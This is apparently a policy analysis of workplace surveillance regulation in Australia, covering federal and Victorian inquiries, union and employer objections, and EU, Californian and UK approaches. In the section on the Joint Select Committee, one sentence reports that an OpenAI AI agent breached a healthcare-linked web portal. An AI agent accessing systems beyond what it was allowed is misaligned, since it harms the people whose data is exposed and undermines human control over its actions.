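Employers can object that a new test would duplicate existing duties. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* reports that commentators made this argument about the New South Wales law on digital work systems, saying the existing safety duty was already broad enough to cover new systems. A national safety review has also proposed protections from workplace surveillance, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). An employer might therefore have to assess the same camera under safety, privacy and employment law.

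Safety law doesn't fully replace the institute's test, because it covers harm to health, and a secret recording can invade a worker's privacy without making her ill. The institute's test overlaps much more with the Privacy Act test, so the objection is a good one there. Parliament could answer much of it by using the same criteria in both Acts and accepting one written assessment for both.

A related objection is cost, because a café owner with one camera can't pay lawyers to assess every tool as a bank can. Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026) comments that it is unclear how far the government took productivity into account in the privacy bill. A one-page checklist from a regulator would probably be enough for the café.

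The burden on larger employers depends partly on what they would lose by giving up intrusive tools. The pooled research found no average gain in performance from monitoring, so many would probably lose little. Some tools improve output or prevent injuries, and employers should be able to justify those under the test, though they would still have to pay for the assessment.

Farthing and colleagues explicitly count complying with the law as a legitimate purpose, which answers Ai Group's concern that surveillance rules could stop employers from meeting their other legal obligations. An employer investigating harassment could read the messages relevant to the complaint, but would have trouble justifying a search of everyone's messages from the past five years.

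### Unions' objections

Unions can object that the test gives workers too little power. A tribunal would decide whether monitoring was reasonable, often after the employer had bought the software. Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, told a federal parliamentary committee that workers get little meaningful consultation and called for a regulator with enforcement powers (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). The United Workers Union has proposed industry-level worker councils with the power to help decide how employers design and use surveillance technology.

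The institute's answer is for unions to negotiate detailed limits in enterprise agreements, which works best where unions are already strong. An agreement can run for up to four years, and a software company may add many new functions in that time. A clause requiring the employer to negotiate before switching on any new monitoring function would therefore stay useful for longer than a list of banned products. Worker councils would give staff more influence, but they would change Australian workplaces much more than a new standard in an existing Act would, and would be harder to get through Parliament.

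Others may want more outright bans. The House of Representatives committee that had earlier recommended a role for the Commission also wanted to ban any sale of workers' personal data to third parties and high-risk uses of worker data, including its disclosure to technology developers, according to HR Leader. Under the institute's proposal, a minister would decide whether to ban a product, and one who disliked regulation might never do so. But a minister can respond to a new product faster than Parliament can, and the general standard would apply in the meantime.

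The bigger weakness is that the power applies to products rather than to particular uses. Teramind can help a bank detect a data leak, or let a manager watch someone's screen all day. A ban would stop both uses, but the manager could still ask the worker to stay on a video call. Prohibiting particular uses, such as recording sound in workers' homes or scoring their emotions for performance reviews, would target the harm more precisely and be harder for a software company to avoid by renaming its product.

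## What governments have done and proposed

Australian politicians had studied workplace monitoring before *Drawing the Line* appeared. A federal and a Victorian parliamentary committee had both recommended new laws, and a second federal committee was examining AI more broadly when the report came out. These inquiries have so far led to more proposals than laws.

### The House of Representatives inquiry

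The first federal inquiry examined the digital transformation of workplaces and ended in January 2025 with the Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* (2025). The House of Representatives committee that ran it accepted that employers need data about their staff and can have good reasons to monitor them, but it was concerned about excessive monitoring. Much of its evidence on that came from unions.

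Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology found that all but one of the popular monitoring products offered a covert mode, which hides the software from workers (Parliament of Australia). This is good evidence of what employers can buy, but it doesn't show how many of them use covert mode.

The committee also heard from the Victorian Trades Hall Council about a young copywriter whose manager moved her into separate breakout rooms, where he sexually harassed and bullied her. This is probably a fuller account of the Zoom case in the October report. If so, the case was at least 21 months old when the institute published it, and the harassment may explain her resignation better than the monitoring does.

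The Trades Hall Council also proposed a way to tell legitimate monitoring from illegitimate. It considered monitoring of processes legitimate if nobody could trace the data to a particular worker. Monitoring of performance could be either, depending on its use, and monitoring of people's health, private lives or attitudes to management was illegitimate. This test is simpler than the institute's but doesn't work well for safety, because an alarm for a technician working alone is useless unless it identifies her.

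The most extreme case the committee described involved little new technology. During a 2017 dispute at a Queensland mine, the employer and a security firm ran a "full scale intelligence operation" against workers taking industrial action. Agents used charter planes to track workers and filmed them at home and out with their families.

Besides a complaints role for the Fair Work Commission and a ban on selling workers' data, the committee recommended that the government:

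- require employers to consult workers about surveillance and about the data that AI systems use
- prohibit surveillance relating to a protected attribute, such as pregnancy or political opinion
- develop a safety code that limits the use of AI where it threatens workers' mental health
- give workers a right to an explanation, following the European model
- stop software from making final decisions about staff without human oversight.

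The last recommendation would have addressed the case of the shop worker in Rishworth's speech, whose warning the software issued directly. The rule on protected attributes would have helped the miners less, because the Fair Work Act protects union activity in a separate provision. A ban worded this way might not cover an employer that spies on strikers.

The committee also asked the government to consider whether the Fair Work Commission and the Fair Work Ombudsman had enough resources to support the extra consultation, but it didn't ask whether there were enough resources to handle privacy complaints.

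Business groups objected. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, said the "union-backed approach" would add red tape and slow the adoption of technology, and warned against letting unions "dictate decisions about workplace technology" (O'Neill, 2025, *Report details ‘serious, harmful’ data and privacy breaches of workers*). The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry also criticised the report, according to OHS Reps' *AI AND THE FUTURE OF WORK*.

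Black's warning about unions overstates what the committee proposed, since an employer that has to consult workers can still make the final decision. His point about red tape is stronger, because the committee wanted every organisation that uses AI or automated decision-making to disclose this to workers, job applicants and customers. Even a café that uses a rostering app might have to inform its customers.

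### The National AI Plan and the federal response

The federal government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, before it had answered the House committee. The plan aims to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It relies on existing laws to minimise harm, according to the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology*. The Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, supports that approach and sees rules for specific technologies as a last resort.

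The House committee had asked the government to classify AI used for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, and to adopt mandatory safeguards for all high-risk AI.

Relying on existing laws makes sense where they already cover the harm, as safety law does for dangerous work targets. But it doesn't help where the law has a gap that has little to do with AI, as with screenshots in Melbourne and Brisbane.

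The Australian Government (2026) responded to the House report in March, 14 months after its publication and after a federal election. The government presented AI mainly as an economic opportunity. It cited a Productivity Commission estimate that AI would raise productivity by at least 2.3 percent over a decade, worth $116 billion in GDP, but called such estimates highly uncertain. Even if the estimate is right, it is a weak argument against limiting monitoring, because most of the gain would presumably come from AI that helps people do their work. The pooled research found no average gain in performance from monitoring workers.

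The response was more favourable to consultation. It cited case studies from several countries in which employers and workers often credited consultation for the success of AI projects. It also said the Australian Public Service Commission was working with agencies and unions on guidance for consulting federal public servants about AI. Private employers could copy that guidance, but it wouldn't bind them.

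The institute argues that the government has "a clear mandate" for surveillance reform because it put workers at the centre of the National AI Plan (Information Age). This reading is generous, because a government could deliver all the measures for workers listed in the response without changing the law on monitoring. The response says the plan reflects a commitment to dignity at work, but those measures are mostly about training and skills. In October 2026 the institute was still asking for a complaints channel at the Fair Work Commission, 21 months after the House committee had recommended one.

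Governments could also address AI monitoring through safety law. On 19 October 2026, the day before the institute published its report, a review of the national model safety laws called for a strategy on AI and other new technologies. According to the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the strategy would address surveillance, the allocation and intensity of work, and workers' loss of control over their jobs. Unions also want the right to take employers to court over serious safety breaches when a regulator won't. A strategy doesn't create legal duties by itself, and each state decides whether to adopt changes to the model laws. Victoria has never adopted the model laws, so its workers would depend on changes to the state's own safety law.

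### Victoria's proposals

Victoria's parliamentary inquiry recommended in May 2025 that employers be required to show that any surveillance was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The state government responded in November 2025, and in July 2026 it proposed measures to stop companies from "spying on workers at work".

Under two of the measures, employers could collect biometric data only if they had no less intrusive alternative, and they could not use biometrics to read workers' emotions. iTnews' *Vic Labor moots workplace AI and biometrics surveillance curbs* adds that the proposals could also affect how human resources departments use AI.

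The first rule applies the necessity step of the institute's test to one kind of data. Serco's argument about workers clocking in for one another might justify biometrics at a site where this is a proven problem, but would be harder to accept for 38 leisure centres at once.

These two rules wouldn't have stopped Safetrac from recording its staff. A voice recording isn't normally biometric data unless software uses the voice to identify someone. Screenshots and keystroke logs would also fall outside both rules. The inquiry's broader recommendation would have covered all of these.

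The measures were still proposals when Information Age described them on 22 October 2026. Victoria's election was fixed for 28 November, so any measure Parliament had not passed by then would depend on the next government.

### The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

The federal Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to the campaign group GetUp, which complained that the two main parties dominated the committee. The committee had only about three months to cover a much wider subject than the House inquiry's.

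The committee soon gave much of its attention to an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, which had breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June. The public didn't learn of the breach until September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee sent the Prime Minister early advice on 12 October. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models. It also asked the government to review copyright.

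#### Evidence about workers

Santow told the committee the following week that workers in all sectors were too often under "almost constant surveillance on their work-issued or personal devices" and that this was causing real harm. "Almost constant" fairly describes Teramind's monitoring on a Safetrac laptop, but the available surveys can't show how many workers are monitored that closely.

Unions asked for more transparency and stronger enforcement. McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*, reports that the Australian Services Union wanted a worker-first approach and more transparency about how AI would change workplaces. Donnelly, of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, told the committee in early November that existing rules didn't adequately protect staff from surveillance and didn't stop employers from using people's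 work to train AI systems without proper consent.

She mainly proposed a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work. She wanted the rules in place before the government allowed large American companies to train their models in Australia (Sugue). That timing would give the government some bargaining power with AI developers, but it has little to do with most monitoring, because employers can already buy keystroke software regardless of where models are trained.

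Donnelly's main example was National Australia Bank, which had just announced 2,500 job cuts. She said its management wouldn't confirm to the union whether AI was involved. The bank's chief executive publicly denied a connection. The dispute supports her complaint that employers explain too little, but it isn't evidence about monitoring. She did include "Is my boss tracking me in the changeroom?" among the questions workers were asking.

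A workplace AI regulator could inspect a system before anyone complains, which the Fair Work Commission can't easily do. But if the regulator could act only on AI, it would have no power over an ordinary camera in a changing room or a compulsory video call. The institute's proposal is better in this respect because its test would apply to any kind of monitoring.

Employers made their most detailed objections to new monitoring rules in the earlier inquiries. Companies that commented on the Joint Select Committee's work in November mostly discussed other topics. Simon Crow of ADP, a payroll and human resources company, said that employers should help staff understand how AI will be used and where human judgement remains essential. In ADP's research, only 13 percent of Australian workers expected AI to have a positive impact on their job responsibilities in the coming year (Dynamic Business'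 *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). The accounting software company Xero asked for practical support for small businesses.

#### The final report

The committee published its final report in late November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. The published summaries include nothing on monitoring. The closest recommendation in Dynamic Business' account is that the government encourage "earlier, genuine consultation" before a workplace starts using an AI tool. The committee had heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them.

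The newer recommendation would only encourage consultation, so it is weaker than the House committee's 2025 recommendation to strengthen employers' legal obligation to consult before, during and after introducing new technology. Consulting before launch would also miss monitoring functions added later, as in Microsoft Teams.

The committee also supported an AI Safety Regulator. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, had raised the idea on 10 November when he announced mandatory safety and security protections for AI. This may not be the regulator Donnelly asked for. If its job is to check AI companies for dangerous models, it may have no power over an employer that misuses ordinary software. Parliament could give it both jobs, but the regulator would then need inspectors who understand workplaces as well as people who can test advanced AI.

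Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* collects reactions from five technology companies, which discussed data rules, scams, cybersecurity and support for small businesses. An executive at the work-management software company Asana said the committee had called for a framework based on risk, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Those principles could support limits on monitoring if the government applied them to employers.

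David Pocock, an independent senator, wrote a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes his complaint that the committee was "completely silent" on some issues of fundamental concern to the community and too weak on others. The proposals described in the article are about data centres and copyright, and include a 5 percent levy on data centre revenue. Pocock said that Australians were already losing jobs to AI, but the article does not mention any proposal from him to limit monitoring.

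When the committee reported, none of its recommendations was law, and the government had yet to consider them. The Australian Government (2026) took about 16 months to respond to an earlier Senate inquiry into AI, which reported in November 2024 and received its response on 1 April 2026. If this committee waits as long as the last two committees did, it will receive a response in early 2028. However, the 2025 election delayed both of those earlier responses, and the government can act on a recommendation without responding formally.

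### Three foreign approaches

The European Union, California and the United Kingdom have been more specific. Each has chosen a different way to limit monitoring, and only the European measure was clearly in force in early December 2026.

| | European Union | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | A ban on one use of AI | Several bans, plus human oversight | Negotiation with workers' representatives |
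| What it covers | Inferring workers' emotions | Discipline and dismissal by AI alone, AI surveillance in bathrooms, emotion tracking, brain data | Plans to introduce surveillance technology |
| In force? | Since February 2025 | Probably from January 2027 | No, still a proposal |

#### The European Union bans emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the employer gives notice or obtains consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

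Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion under the Act, so a transport company can still use a camera that warns a drowsy driver. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice, so it doesn't cover software that judges the mood of a written message.

The European ban wouldn't apply to the software in the Finance Sector Union's example about rainy weather if it worked only from a transcript, although the rating would be just as unfair. Victoria's proposed ban might not cover such software either, because it too is about biometrics.

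The Act classifies most other AI that monitors or evaluates workers as high-risk, so it is allowed but must meet requirements such as human oversight. Those requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The ban's effect is hard to measure because, if it works, employers never buy the products and there are few cases to count. A fall in sales of emotion recognition software to European employers would be useful evidence only when compared with sales elsewhere, since employers might also lose interest because the software is unreliable.

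#### California requires a person in the decision

California passed four laws on AI and work in 2026. Lansing reports that SB 947 stops employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss people without human oversight. AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and AB 1883 bans employers from using AI tools to track or predict workers' emotions and from collecting their neural data. The fourth law concerns layoffs caused by AI. New Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so employers probably don't have to comply with these yet.

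SB 947 replaced SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026), he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements" and said it didn't directly address misuse. The June version of SB 947 still required employers to give written notice when they used automated decision systems, but with clearer rules.

The value of human oversight depends on what the reviewer has to do. A supermarket manager who watches footage of a cashier's errors could notice that the barcode was faulty. With 60 warnings to approve in an hour, she would have one minute for each and would probably accept most of them. A useful rule would therefore require that the reviewer see the evidence and have the authority to overrule the software.

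Another Californian bill, SB 238, would have required employers to give annual written notice of the monitoring tools they use and the data they collect. A state website would have published the notices, allowing workers to compare employers and giving researchers much better data than any Australian poll provides. A legislative committee postponed the bill in July 2025. California's consumer privacy laws already give workers limited rights to find out what personal data certain businesses hold about them, and to correct or delete it. UC Riverside describes California as the only US state that explicitly extends such rights to workers.

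The new laws are too recent to have shown any effect, but California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, offers some evidence. It makes employers disclose productivity targets and bars targets that compromise workers' rights and safety. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses, or about $100 per violation. Amazon appealed, saying it didn't use fixed quotas. The case shows that a regulator can enforce rules on algorithmic management against a very large company, but judging whether the warehouses became safer would require injury rates from before and after.

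Workers under the Woolworths Framework already knew about the 100 percent standard, so a similar law in Australia would have changed little if it had only required disclosure. If it had also banned unsafe targets, it could have given them a way to challenge the standard before they went on strike.

#### The United Kingdom proposes negotiation

The British government consulted the public in 2026 on workplace monitoring technology. *Make Work Pay*, the September response from the TUC, Britain's main union federation, quotes the commitment behind the consultation. The governing Labour Party had promised that, at a minimum, proposals to introduce surveillance technology would be "subject to consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" with trade unions. Where there was no union, employers would negotiate with elected staff representatives. The new rule would not override existing collective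 agreements on surveillance.

British employers already have to consult on large redundancies "with a view to reaching agreement", but they can go ahead if honest negotiations fail. If a monitoring law used the same words in the same way, a company would have to explain screenshot monitoring to its staff and consider alternatives, but could then introduce it over their objections.

This approach could cover far more than the European ban, because workers can negotiate over any tool, including an ordinary camera. They can also agree on details that legislation is unlikely to cover, such as who may watch the footage and when the employer must delete it. The Australian Capital Territory already requires good-faith consultation about surveillance, but the British proposal would go further by requiring negotiation.

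The TUC says that employers often introduce monitoring without consulting anyone, and that this makes the technology less effective and less fair. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70 percent had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. Union members are not typical of all workers, and the survey is six years old. Its result is consistent with a 2026 American survey reported by UC Riverside, in which 56 percent of workers said their employers had not consulted them about how AI tools are used in their work.

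Britain has no rule making negotiation compulsory, so there is no British evidence yet of what one would achieve. In the United States, the UC Berkeley Labor Center has collected more than 175 union agreements on technology at work. The agreements show that unions can win written limits, but not how well employers keep to those limits or whether workers are better off.

Negotiation also depends on workers having someone to represent them. A union at a large warehouse can hire an expert to examine pick-rate software. At a company like Safetrac, with 70 employees, an elected representative might have no training, and the chief executive could dismiss her. And an employer that wants to monitor people secretly will not open negotiations about it.
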